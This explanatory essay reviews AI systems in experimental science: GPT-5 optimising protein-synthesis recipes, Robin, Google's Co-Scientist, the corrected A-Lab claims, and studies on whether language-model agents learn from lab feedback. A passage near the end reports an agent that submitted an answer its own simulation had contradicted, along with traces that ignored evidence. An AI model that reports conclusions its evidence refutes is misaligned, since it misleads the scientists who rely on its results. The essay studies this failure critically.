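There is good evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful chemistry. Before it had access to the paper on the earlier recipe, it suggested ribose, potassium phosphate and a cheaper form of RNA's building blocks, all of which the paper had found important. A language model playing the role of a senior scientist was less useful. It scored the designs in rounds 0 to 2, but some of the best mixtures came from designs it had scored low.

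The headline cost also comes from reactions in small tubes that people filled by hand. In the plates that the robots used, the same mixture made only 0.29 grams per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it. So GPT-5 was mostly optimising reactions under conditions that differed from those of the final comparison. Another of its recipes made 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, though the results varied widely.

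Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins. A standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* reports that the earlier recipe, from Northwestern University, worked for more than 20 proteins. The Northwestern team found it after testing 1,231 formulations, compared with roughly 30,000 in the six GPT-5 rounds, although that team was trying to reduce only the cost of the reagents. OpenAI's result is an improvement for one protein, and a team that needs a different protein may have to repeat some of the search.

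### Robin and the people at the bench

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, chooses experiments and analyses the data, but people do all the physical work. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin combines three agents, Crow, which reviews the literature, Falcon, which evaluates candidate drugs, and Finch, which analyses data.

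The retina depends on a layer of support cells that swallow waste. Robin hypothesised from the literature that helping these cells swallow more would slow the disease. Researchers tested ten of the drugs it proposed, and Finch found that one called Y-27632 made the cells swallow more. The drug blocks ROCK, an enzyme that many kinds of cell use. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in treated cells. The researchers did so, and Finch found higher activity in a gene that helps cells pump out fats. Robin also used the first results to choose a second set of drugs. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors already prescribe for glaucoma.

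The project, including building Robin, took two and a half months. Rodriques and colleagues credit Robin with every hypothesis, choice of experiment and data analysis. *Nature* published the work in May 2026. The paper includes further tests in human retinal cells and another candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Nobody has yet shown that either drug helps people with dry macular degeneration, and Nature Asia notes that such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

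Some people on Twitter called the ripasudil idea obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the FutureHouse team says that, as far as it knows, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration, but earlier papers came close to doing so. *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases*, a 2017 review, has a section on ROCK as a target in macular degeneration, though its examples mostly concern the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. In 2020, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* reported tests of ripasudil on the same type of retinal cell and discussed macular degeneration as a reason to study it.

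The drug, the cells and the disease had therefore already appeared together. Robin's more original idea was to use such a drug to help the cells clear waste. The FutureHouse team says the finding is not a "move 37", a reference to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo.

### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist, which is unrelated to Coscientist, focuses on finding a hypothesis worth testing. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the system as a group of agents built on the company's Gemini model. After a scientist supplies a goal, one agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and another groups similar ones so that the search stays broad. A reviewing agent looks for errors and checks whether each idea is new. Another agent then refines and combines the best hypotheses, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the system writes a research proposal for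 the scientist.

The system ranks hypotheses in a tournament, using simulated debates between pairs. It scores them with a version of Elo, the rating system used in chess. In standard Elo, hypothesis A, with rating *R*ₐ, has an expected chance of beating hypothesis B, with rating *R*ᵦ, of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

After the debate, A's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E* is A's chance of winning as predicted from the ratings, and *K* controls how fast ratings move. A hypothesis therefore gains the most by beating highly rated rivals. If *K* is 32 and A and B both start at 1,200, a win for A raises its rating to 1,216 and lowers B's to 1,184. A's chance of winning a rematch is then about 55%, so a second win would add only about 14 or 15 points.

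Elo works well in chess because the rules determine who won. In this tournament, a language model picks the winner, so a high rating means that the model favored the hypothesis over others. Google DeepMind says most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses, including checking claims against papers and databases. These checks should remove many factual errors, but they can't establish whether a new hypothesis is true. To find out how useful the tournament is, researchers would need to test hypotheses with high and low ratings and compare how often each group succeeds.

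Google DeepMind has worked with outside laboratories on problems including antimicrobial resistance, plant immunity and liver fibrosis. Scripps AI Enablement credits Co-Scientist with hits against cancer in laboratory tests outside the body. These experiments confirm that some of Co-Scientist's proposals have the predicted effect, but a list of successes does not show how often the proposals work.

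Critics have asked how much of this is discovery. In a commentary reported by Clinical Laboratory International, the computational biologist Olivier Elemento argues that the confirmed hypotheses from both Co-Scientist and Robin largely recombine facts already in the literature. Co-Scientist's developers conclude in their paper that it shows promise for speeding up scientists' work, not for replacing them.

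Recombining published facts can also be valuable. King gives the example of Don Swanson, who in 1986 linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Some papers connected fish oil to blood thickness and others connected blood thickness to the disorder, but nobody had published the direct link. An AI system that finds many such links would be useful even if every fact it needed was already in print. But finding them is weak evidence that the system could explain something when the necessary facts haven't been published.

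### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, which Ceder runs at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. Software trained on the literature proposes a recipe, and robots mix the ingredients, heat them and measure the product with X-rays. If the recipe fails, the software uses the result to propose another. The team reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Ceder has said that making one by hand can take months.

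The robots had certainly made powders. The dispute was about what the powders were. The A-Lab identified them by X-ray diffraction, in which layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles. Bragg's law gives these angles:

*nλ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the X-rays, *d* is the distance between layers, *θ* is the angle between the beam and the layers, and *n* is a whole number. With a common X-ray source (*λ* = 1.541 ångströms), layers 2.00 ångströms apart give a peak where the beam turns by 45.3°. At 2.02 ångströms, the peak moves to 44.8°. Software compares the whole pattern of peaks with the patterns that known or predicted crystals would produce.

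Different crystals can have nearly the same X-ray pattern. In the double perovskites from the first section, for example, two metals can alternate regularly or mix at random. Regular alternation adds peaks, but these can be very faint if the two metals scatter X-rays to a similar degree. A powder may also contain several compounds whose peaks overlap. Software may then report the expected new, ordered crystal when the robot has made a disordered one that chemists already know.

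After publication, outside researchers questioned whether the diffraction data supported the identifications and whether the compounds were new. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge both concerns in their *Author Correction*. The team reanalyzed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. According to Briefly's summary of the changes, *Author correction*, the reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The team also explained that "new" had meant new to the software that made the predictions, not necessarily new to science.

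The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports that the lab made 36 of 57 target compounds, or 63%. Its original title had "novel" instead of "inorganic". Producing 36 predicted compounds in 17 days is still impressive, and four uncertain cases out of 40 are not many. The loss of novelty is more serious, because a robot that makes known compounds quickly is much less remarkable than one that discovers new ones.

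Two reviews from 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* and *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still give the original figure of 41 new compounds, perhaps because they went to press before the correction.

Even when a physical measurement is accurate, it can be misinterpreted. For example, an X-ray instrument can record every peak correctly while the software assigns the peaks to the wrong crystal. In a closed loop, the system may then stop working on a compound it has not made, or use the false success to choose the next recipe. A different kind of measurement, or an expert who knows which similar crystals to rule out, might reveal the error.

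### Keeping the robots running

The A-Lab still needs people at night. Scientific American reports that experiments stop when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and the robots can't always restart them. A graduate student gets an email and a Slack message and tries to fix the problem from bed, using the laboratory's cameras. During the day, people improve the machines and decide what to study. The laboratory runs through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so it loses far more experiments than a person would when a fault stops it for a night.

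*Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* defines full automation to include handling safety hazards and maintaining the equipment, such as cleaning and calibrating it. The A-Lab does not meet that standard. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, told Scientific American that automation in his laboratory is about where Waymo's driverless cars were five years ago. But some systems already need few staff. The $1 million system for cow microbes runs with one automation engineer and one microbiologist.

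Written protocols leave out other human work. When the A-Lab was new, one commercial machine had a start button that the robots could not press, so Ceder's team attached a fake finger to it. At Ginkgo, GPT-5's notebook entries contained criticism of the large differences between identical reactions, but staff had to solve the problem. They diluted some ingredients so that the robot could dispense them accurately, made the tyrosine solution more alkaline and replaced one carbohydrate with a shorter-chain version so that less material came out of solution. They also tested the new solutions by hand.

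None of this requires a new scientific theory, but without it GPT-5 would have chosen recipes from much noisier data. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that laboratory work still involves practical details that need experienced operators. A model could learn some of these details if people recorded them. Someone may notice others, such as a powder that sticks or a solution that turns cloudy overnight, only by looking at the equipment.

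## Do language models learn from experimental results?

GPT-5's protein mixtures at Ginkgo got cheaper over the six rounds, but this doesn't prove that it learned from the results. People improved the materials along the way, and GPT-5 may have reached some of the recipes from what it already knew about biochemistry. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a task they can run hundreds of times, both with and without giving the model the results, and most have used genetic screens.

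### The task

In a genetic screen, biologists switch genes off or turn them up, usually one gene per cell, and measure the effect. Humans have about 19,000 genes that code for proteins, and anywhere from a handful to a few thousand may be hits, meaning that changing them has the effect the biologists want. If testing every gene would cost too much, they can test a batch and use the results to choose the next one. The aim is to find as many hits as possible with a fixed number of tests.

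Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Biology-in-the-loop* an experiment on cells from a neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. The biologists treated the cells with RSL3, a drug that kills them by blocking the protein GPX4, and looked for genes that protect the cells when made more active. A first batch of 99 genes contained 12 hits. One was the gene for GPX4 itself, as expected. But all eight genes of the COQ family, which help make an antioxidant, failed to protect the cells, and so did nine of the ten CHMP genes. An agent that learns from these results should probably use few of its next 100 tests on similar genes.

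An agent can find hits in two ways. It can use prior knowledge from the literature, such as the fact that GPX4 protects cells against RSL3. It can also learn in context, for example by changing its plan after reading in its prompt that the COQ genes failed. The total number of hits doesn't measure how much each contributed.

The tests below nearly all replay experiments that biologists have already finished. The agent names a gene, and software looks up the recorded result.

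### Bayesian optimisation

Statisticians had a method for this kind of problem long before language models. Bayesian optimisation has two parts. The surrogate model is a statistical model that stands in for the experiment. It predicts the effect of each untested gene and how uncertain that prediction is, based on the results for similar genes. The acquisition function turns these predictions into a choice of what to test next. A common one, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each gene *g* the score

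*μ*(*g*) + *β* · *σ*(*g*)

where *μ* is the predicted effect, *σ* is the uncertainty and *β* sets how much the method values exploration. Here is an example with invented numbers and *β* = 1.

| Gene | Results so far | *μ* | *σ* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two similar genes were hits | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| B | No similar gene tested | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | Several similar genes failed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

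The method tests gene B, because its effect could be large and the result will improve predictions for genes like it. With *β* = 0, it would choose gene A. After each batch, the method refits the surrogate model, and all the scores change. The robot Eve chose compounds in a similar way.

The surrogate model relies on similarities between genes, so each gene needs a numerical description, called an embedding. The method also performs badly in the first round because it has no results to learn from. A language model trained on text about many of the genes can make sensible guesses straight away.

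### BioDiscoveryAgent

*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) replaced both the surrogate model and the acquisition function with a language model. In each round, the agent gets a prompt that describes the experiment and lists the results so far. It then writes a reflection, a research plan and a list of genes to test next. It can also search the literature, look up genes that share a biological pathway with earlier hits, or have a second model criticise its choices. These tools helped the small model Claude 3 Haiku but not the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training may already have covered much of what the tools returned.

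Over five rounds of 128 genes each, the agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet found on average 21% more hits than the best Bayesian optimisation method on each of six datasets. The advantage was 46% when Roohani and colleagues left out essential genes, which cells need to survive and which are hits in many screens. But the 21% average depends heavily on one dataset, unpublished measurements of CAR-T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack cancer. The agent found 88% more hits than the best alternative on that dataset, and between 11% fewer and 11% more on the other five. The CAR-T result is still impressive, because the model could not have seen those data in training.

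Roohani and colleagues also tested whether the agent used its results. On one dataset, with 30 rounds of 32 genes, they compared the full agent with one version that saw no results and another that saw results but not the goal of the experiment. The full agent did best. The version without results started well, but the version with only results eventually overtook it. This suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could learn from results, at least over many small rounds on this dataset.

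### Shuffling the results

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) used a stricter control in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. They gave the agent the usual prompt but randomly reassigned the results among the genes it had tested. In the neuroblastoma example, the prompt would still list 99 genes and 12 hits, but the hits might now include COQ genes and leave out GPX4. Shuffling removes only the link between genes and results. If an agent finds just as many hits with shuffled results, the true results weren't helping it.

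The table gives the average number of hits over five runs of BioDiscoveryAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no tools. Each run had five rounds of 128 genes.

| Dataset | Random choice | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 (an immune signal) | 23.8 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG (another immune signal) | 26.0 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale (immune cells near tumours) | 35.0 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
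| Sanchez (the protein tau in neurons) | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down (also tau) | 34.6 | 51.8 | 57.6 |

The averages across the five datasets are 53.1 hits with true results and 54.1 with shuffled ones. Five runs per dataset could miss a gain of a few hits, but there is no sign of a large one. On IL2 and IFNG the agent still found two to three times as many hits as random choice, so its prior knowledge was useful there. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B, didn't benefit from true results either. (On some datasets Gupta and colleagues could not reproduce the scores in the BioDiscoveryAgent paper, possibly because Anthropic had updated the model.)

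They also compared the agent with two classical methods that used embeddings from the same open models. Linear UCB, which fits a simple linear formula to the results, beat the agent in 8 of 10 comparisons. A Gaussian process, a more flexible surrogate model, beat it in only 5 of 10. The Gaussian process found 147.8 hits on IL2, several times as many as the agent, but only 23 on IFNG, slightly worse than random choice. Linear UCB did even better with embeddings from Achilles, a project that screened genes in hundreds of cancer cell lines. With those embeddings, it beat the published scores of BioDiscoveryAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all four datasets they shared.

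Gupta and colleagues then combined the two approaches in a hybrid method. The language model names five genes, and a simple program fills the batch with the untested genes most similar to them. With Llama-3.1-8B, the hybrid found 163.3 hits on IL2, while BioDiscoveryAgent found 63.4 with the same model and a tool for finding similar genes. When random genes replaced the language model's choices in the version using Claude 4 Sonnet, hits on IL2 fell from 179.4 to 76.

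The hybrid did less well with molecules. In a search for molecules with high ionisation energy (the energy needed to remove an electron), Linear UCB found 283 and the best hybrid about 200. A language model's training data probably mentions most human genes by name, but it contains little about most individual molecules.

### A newer model and a different result

Six months later, researchers at the biotechnology company Owkin got the opposite result in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026). They used a public collection of microscope images of cells in which biologists had knocked out about 8,000 genes one at a time. Software had measured thousands of features in each image, such as the brightness of the nucleus. For each of ten features, the agent had ten rounds of 100 tests to find the genes that affect it. The researchers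 repeated every condition ten times per feature, for 800 runs. A run with a language model cost about $1.50.

| Method | Average hits in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no results | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results, extra measurements and a list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

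The paper's headline figure of 53.4% more discoveries with feedback is for the agent in the last row. That agent also saw the ten features each gene affected most and kept a list of hypotheses about the mechanism. Results alone raised the number of hits by 44%, from 20.4 to 29.3, and shuffling the results removed the whole gain.

The agent's written reasoning suggests that it used results to find related genes. Many proteins work in complexes, so knocking out any part of a complex often has a similar effect. When the agent found one hit in a complex, it tested the other members. When it was not given results, it kept returning to the same broad categories of genes. In one such run, its first-round picks included a hit, the gene CHD4, but without seeing that result it could not learn that related genes were worth testing.

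The benefit varied widely between features. Seeing experimental results raised the average number of hits from 17.0 to 43.1 on one feature, but only from 12.8 to 14.3 on another. On the first feature, the agent that saw results noticed that hits from apparently unrelated pathways all changed the texture of the nucleus in the same way, and concluded that they stopped cells from dividing.

Part of the learning happened outside the model. The scaffold counted the first letters of the hits' names and added the most common ones to the prompt. Related genes often have similar names, so this was a useful hint about which gene families to try. The hint can't explain the whole result, because the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 got it too, and its average rose only from 20.1 hits without results to 21.8 with them, which was not a statistically significant difference.

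Sonnet 4.5 also had trouble following instructions. Of the genes it proposed, 33% were not in the collection when it worked without results and 45% when it had them, compared with about 3% and 9% for Sonnet 4.6. Wainrib and colleagues call these proposals hallucinations, but most were real genes, from sensible families, that the experiment had not covered. The scaffold replaced them with random genes, so nearly half of Sonnet 4.5's tests were of random genes when it had results.

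A rough calculation suggests that the random replacements matter a lot. Random genes were hits 1.1% of the time. If we subtract the hits that the replacements should have produced, about 3.1% of the valid genes that each model chose using results were hits. Sonnet 4.5 made fewer valid choices, and a model's earliest choices may be its best, so the two models were not necessarily equal. But Sonnet 4.5 may have learned more from results than its total suggests and then failed to act on what it learned. Wainrib and colleagues point out that Sonnet 4.6 may also know more biology or handle long prompts better.

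### Learning from past screens

Edwards and colleagues, at the biotechnology company Genentech, tested a wider range of models and experiments. They collected 1,389 screens that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to switch genes off or change their activity, and reserved 20 of the more recent ones for the final test. Each method chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice.

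| Method | Without results | With results |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 3.65 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.38 | 4.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 4.81 |
| AssayFormer, trained on past screens | – | 4.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro for three rounds, then AssayFormer | – | 5.67 |

For the runs without results, Edwards and colleagues still listed the genes the model had tested but removed the labels that marked each one as a hit or a miss. Removing the labels lowered the score of every language model they tried, so these models use results. Seeing the labels improved scores by about 10% for GLM-5.1 and 8% for Gemini, much less than Wainrib and colleagues found. Without results, Gemini kept about nine-tenths of its advantage over random choice.

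AssayFormer is a small neural network, with 4.4 million parameters, that Edwards and colleagues trained to choose genes. It reads a description of the screen and the results so far, then scores every gene. Its training used 1,349 past screens and had three stages. First, a statistical method gave each gene an embedding based on which other genes tended to be hits in the same screens. The network then learned to predict hits from partial results. Finally, to learn specifically from new results, it practised complete searches and was rewarded only for hits beyond those that a version without access to results would have found.

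In one screen, 169 genes affected NF-κB, a protein that helps control inflammation. After three rounds, AssayFormer had tested 300 genes and found 24 of them. Its next batch of 100 contained 11 more. When Edwards and colleagues hid the earlier results from AssayFormer, it chose a batch with only 7.

AssayFormer did much better with embeddings based on past screens than with ones based on written descriptions of genes, where it scored only 2.60. Textbooks often don't group together the genes that are hits in the same experiments. This may partly explain why a model trained mostly on text is slow to learn which hits go together.

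On its own, AssayFormer scored almost the same as the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol (4.83 against 4.81), but Sol found a larger share of all hits (25.2% against 23.2%). The score doesn't penalise a method for choosing genes that the original screen left out, and AssayFormer chose more of them. AssayFormer beat the weaker language models and gained more from results than any of them.

The best system, AssayLoop, uses a language model to choose the genes for the first three rounds, when there are few results to learn from, and AssayFormer for the remaining seven. With either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model, it found 5.67 times as many hits as random choice. The Gemini version found 27.7% of all hits after testing about 5% of the candidate genes. AssayFormer searches more widely than a language model. On its own, a language model finds hits quickly at first and then slows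 down, probably because it keeps choosing genes from a narrow range of biological pathways.

A language model can also learn some of this skill through training. Edwards and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on searches by GLM-5.1 and then rewarded it for finding hits. Its score rose from 2.65 to 3.69, still below GLM-5.1's 4.00. AssayFormer kept improving as it was trained on more screens, but a larger network made almost no difference. A laboratory may therefore gain more from keeping complete records of its past screens, including the failures, than from using a larger selection model.

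Twenty screens is a small test, and the comparison may favour the language models. AssayFormer learned from older screens, but the language models' training data may include papers about the test screens. This would raise their scores when they are given no experimental results and leave less to gain from feedback. Wainrib and colleagues raise the same concern about their own data.

### Is repeated feedback worth more than one piece of advice?

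In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) gave the language model, Claude Opus 5, a different job. It could change the settings of a small statistical model, including the rule for choosing which variants to measure next. The statistical model predicted how changing one building block of a protein affects the protein's function. Zeng and Luo ran this on 36 sets of protein measurements. Each run started with 96 measured variants and added 96 more in each of six rounds, since a standard laboratory plate holds 96 samples.

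In one condition, Opus 5 received a report after every round and could then revise the settings. In another, it gave advice only in the first round. The statistical model kept learning from new measurements in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the value of consulting the language model again.

| Condition | Correlation with true ranking | Recovery of the best variants |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, random measurements | 0.54 | 0.349 |
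| Default settings, UCB chooses measurements | 0.53 | 0.383 |
| One recommendation from Opus 5 | 0.54 | 0.390 |
| Advice from Opus 5 in every round | 0.53 | 0.391 |

The correlations are approximate conversions from the transformed scale that Zeng and Luo used. Recovery is the number of the best variants that appear among the model's top 96 predictions, divided by the maximum number possible.

Repeated advice had no detectable benefit over a single recommendation, though Zeng and Luo stress that they have not shown the two to be equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recovery is −0.012 to +0.013, so any average gain was probably small. Replacing the detailed report with a single score also made almost no difference to the correlation.

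One possible explanation is that the best advice did not depend on the details of the results. In several of its first-round explanations, Opus 5 made much the same recommendations for different proteins. It recommended a setting that stops the statistical model from fitting its few measurements too closely, and spreading the next measurements across different kinds of variant. Both are standard practice with 96 data points. Opus 5 still helped when Zeng and Luo fixed the rule for choosing measurements and let it change only the other settings. It improved the ranking under random selection and the recovery of top variants under UCB. They did not test whether a single recommendation would have worked as well in those cases.

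### Changing a choice without improving it

Shuffling can also show whether a model responds to results at all, even if its response doesn't help. In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro choose training settings for neural operators, which are networks that approximate solutions to physical equations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had up to 20 attempts to adapt a network to new conditions, such as a faster-moving wave.

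They went back to decisions in 18 finished runs, shuffled the earlier scores among the settings that had produced them, and asked the model for its next proposal again. As a control, they changed only the format of the scores, for example writing 0.0129 as 1.29e-2. In all 18 runs, shuffling changed the next proposal more than the control did. The extra change was typically equivalent to completely changing one of the 12 settings. One setting, which controls how many steps ahead the network predicts during training, changed in 50% of proposals after shuffling but in only 14% when the model answered the same prompt again.

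So the scores influenced the model's proposals. Chan and Mora Jimenez note that this does not show its responses to the scores were rational or helpful, and they did not continue the searches to find out. The model beat a Bayesian optimiser in 35 of 36 runs, but prior knowledge may account for much of that. Its first proposal, made before it had seen any scores, was typically better than 92% of randomly chosen settings.

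Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, measured only the number of hits. Their agent may also have changed its choices in response to results without finding more hits.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Model | Budget | Comparison | Effect of true results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 rounds of 128 genes | Shuffled results | No gain |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 rounds of 100 genes | No results | 8% more hits, not significant |
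| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 rounds of 100 genes | No results | 44% more hits |
| Edwards and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 rounds of 100 genes | No results | Score 8% higher (4.71 times random choice, against 4.38) |
| Zeng and Luo | Claude Opus 5 | 6 rounds of 96 variants | One recommendation | No gain detected |
| Chan and Mora Jimenez | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 single attempts | Shuffled scores | Choices changed, benefit not tested |

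Better models explain part of the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and the two studies that found a clear benefit in gene screens used models from 2026. The change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 is the most direct evidence, because everything else stayed the same. But a strong model isn't enough, since Opus 5 gained nothing measurable from repeated feedback in the protein task.

The number of rounds probably matters too. In a search with five rounds, results can influence only four choices. In Wainrib and colleagues' study, the gap between the agents with and without results grew over the rounds. Roohani and colleagues saw results overtake prior knowledge only late in a 30-round search. Gupta and colleagues might have found some benefit from results with the same model if they had run more rounds.

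Results are also more useful when one hit helps the agent find others. With the cell images, an agent can follow up a hit by testing other members of the same protein complex, though this strategy suits some of the ten features much better than others. In the protein task, the statistical model was already learning from each measurement, so the language model had less to add.

The choice of control makes a smaller difference. Shuffled results can mislead an agent, so it may do worse with them than with no results. On the feature where Sonnet 4.6 found 43.1 hits with true results and 17.0 without, it found 12.5 with shuffled ones. Averaged over all ten features, true results added 10.9 hits compared with shuffled results and 8.9 compared with none. The 8.9 figure is a better measure of what feedback adds, because a real laboratory would not shuffle its results.

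For an ordinary CRISPR screen, a gain of around 10% from feedback is a more plausible estimate for current language models than 44%. The 10% figure comes from Edwards and colleagues' test of several models on 20 varied screens, while the 44% figure comes from one model and ten measurements of the same set of images. In the same test by Edwards and colleagues, two recent Bayesian methods scored only 2.59 and 2.41, well below the best language models, because they started each screen with no knowledge from earlier ones. AssayFormer shows that a statistical method can compete when it learns from past screens.

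All of these gene and protein studies probably make learning easier than it would be in a laboratory. When an agent replays a finished screen, it is scored against the same labels it sees, so errors in the original measurements can't mislead it about what counts as a hit. In a new experiment, some apparent hits would be false and some real hits would be missed, which would have much the same effect as shuffling part of the results. An agent that tests every relative of a hit could then use its next batch on relatives of a gene that has no real effect.

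## Do the agents reason from evidence, and does better software around the model help?

An agent can find more hits after it sees results and still handle much of its evidence badly, so researchers have to read the records of individual runs to see how agents use evidence. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, did this for a sample from more than 25,000 runs. They concluded that current agents carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically, and that a better scaffold can't fix this on its own. The first claim has reasonable support, although the headline rates probably exaggerate the problem. Later experiments count against the second claim.

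### Eight kinds of task

Ríos-García and colleagues built tasks in eight areas. Four mostly require an agent to carry out a known procedure: simulating a material, modeling a catalyst's surface, training a program to predict a material's energy, and operating an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. In the fifth, the agent plans how to make a molecule within a budget. In the other three, the agent has to work out something hidden. It identifies metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, finds a molecule's structure from its spectra (the problem DENDRAL was built to solve), or reconstructs a network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points.

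The base models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each run with two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as one stream of text, and the scaffold extracts the requests. The other scaffold uses the structured format for tool calls that model providers build into their interfaces.

With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the catalyst surfaces correctly every time. It identified the ions in 60% of the easiest samples and 28% of the hardest, while GPT-4o identified them in 6% of the easiest and none of the hardest. But not all the procedural tasks were easy, since no agent solved the third of the four microscope levels.

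### From a trace to a graph

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the reasoning in 626 ReAct traces, including its own. It first marked each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement about the evidence or a commitment to an answer. It then drew arrows between steps to show relationships, such as a test addressing a hypothesis, a result contradicting it, or a new hypothesis updating an old one. Software searched the resulting graphs for patterns, such as a hypothesis with no arrow to any test.

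In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify an unknown compound and proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from only three. The agent wrote that the compound therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester, but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors. The graph of this run has an arrow for the contradiction but none for an update. In another run, a tool returned 20 candidate structures, including the correct one, but the agent kept guessing structures without consulting the list.

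The table gives the share of traces in which each pattern occurred.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A result that no later step uses | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis with no test | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis ever updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
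| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the patterns changed little with the task. The agent rarely tested a hypothesis in several independent ways, even in areas where it had to work out something hidden, which is where a chemist would do so most.

### Problems with the rates

The 68% figure is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent had a 5% chance of leaving each result unused, independently of the others, about 68% of traces with 22 results would contain at least one unused result (1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68). Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make more tool calls than the other models, so it had more results to leave unused. This may explain why it has the highest rate despite being the most successful model.

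The labelling rules also count every tool output as evidence, even a list of files. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces on procedural tasks and 60% on tasks with something hidden, and such routine outputs may explain some of the difference. Similarly, an agent that never updates its hypothesis may have been right from the start.

Some links may be missing from the graphs. The labelling model read each trace in windows of 20 messages, with an overlap of five. If an agent used a result from message 14 in message 21, no window contained both. The model was also instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about. Three experts who reviewed 25 labelled traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they seem to have judged only the existing labels and not looked for missing links, which affect the rate of ignored evidence.

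The paper is also inconsistent about how often models revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence. One passage in its appendix gives 4% of traces for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the detailed results give 41% and 21%. The higher figures agree with the overall rate of 26%.

An agent's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to which evidence it used. The model may use a result without mentioning it, or discuss one that has no effect on its decision. The experiments with shuffled results avoid this problem because they measure what the agent does.

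Manual review also supports the general finding from the automatic labels. Two experts read 773 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. They marked 1,465 places where an agent repeated tool calls without taking in new information, and only 176 where it recognised a dead end and changed its approach. So these agents often handled evidence poorly, even if the exact rates are uncertain. All three models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may well do better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its hypotheses about twice as often as the older GPT-4o.

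### Model or scaffold?

Ríos-García and colleagues next estimated how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. They gave each model separate sets of questions on the knowledge and the reasoning that each area requires, and estimated its ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The chance that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

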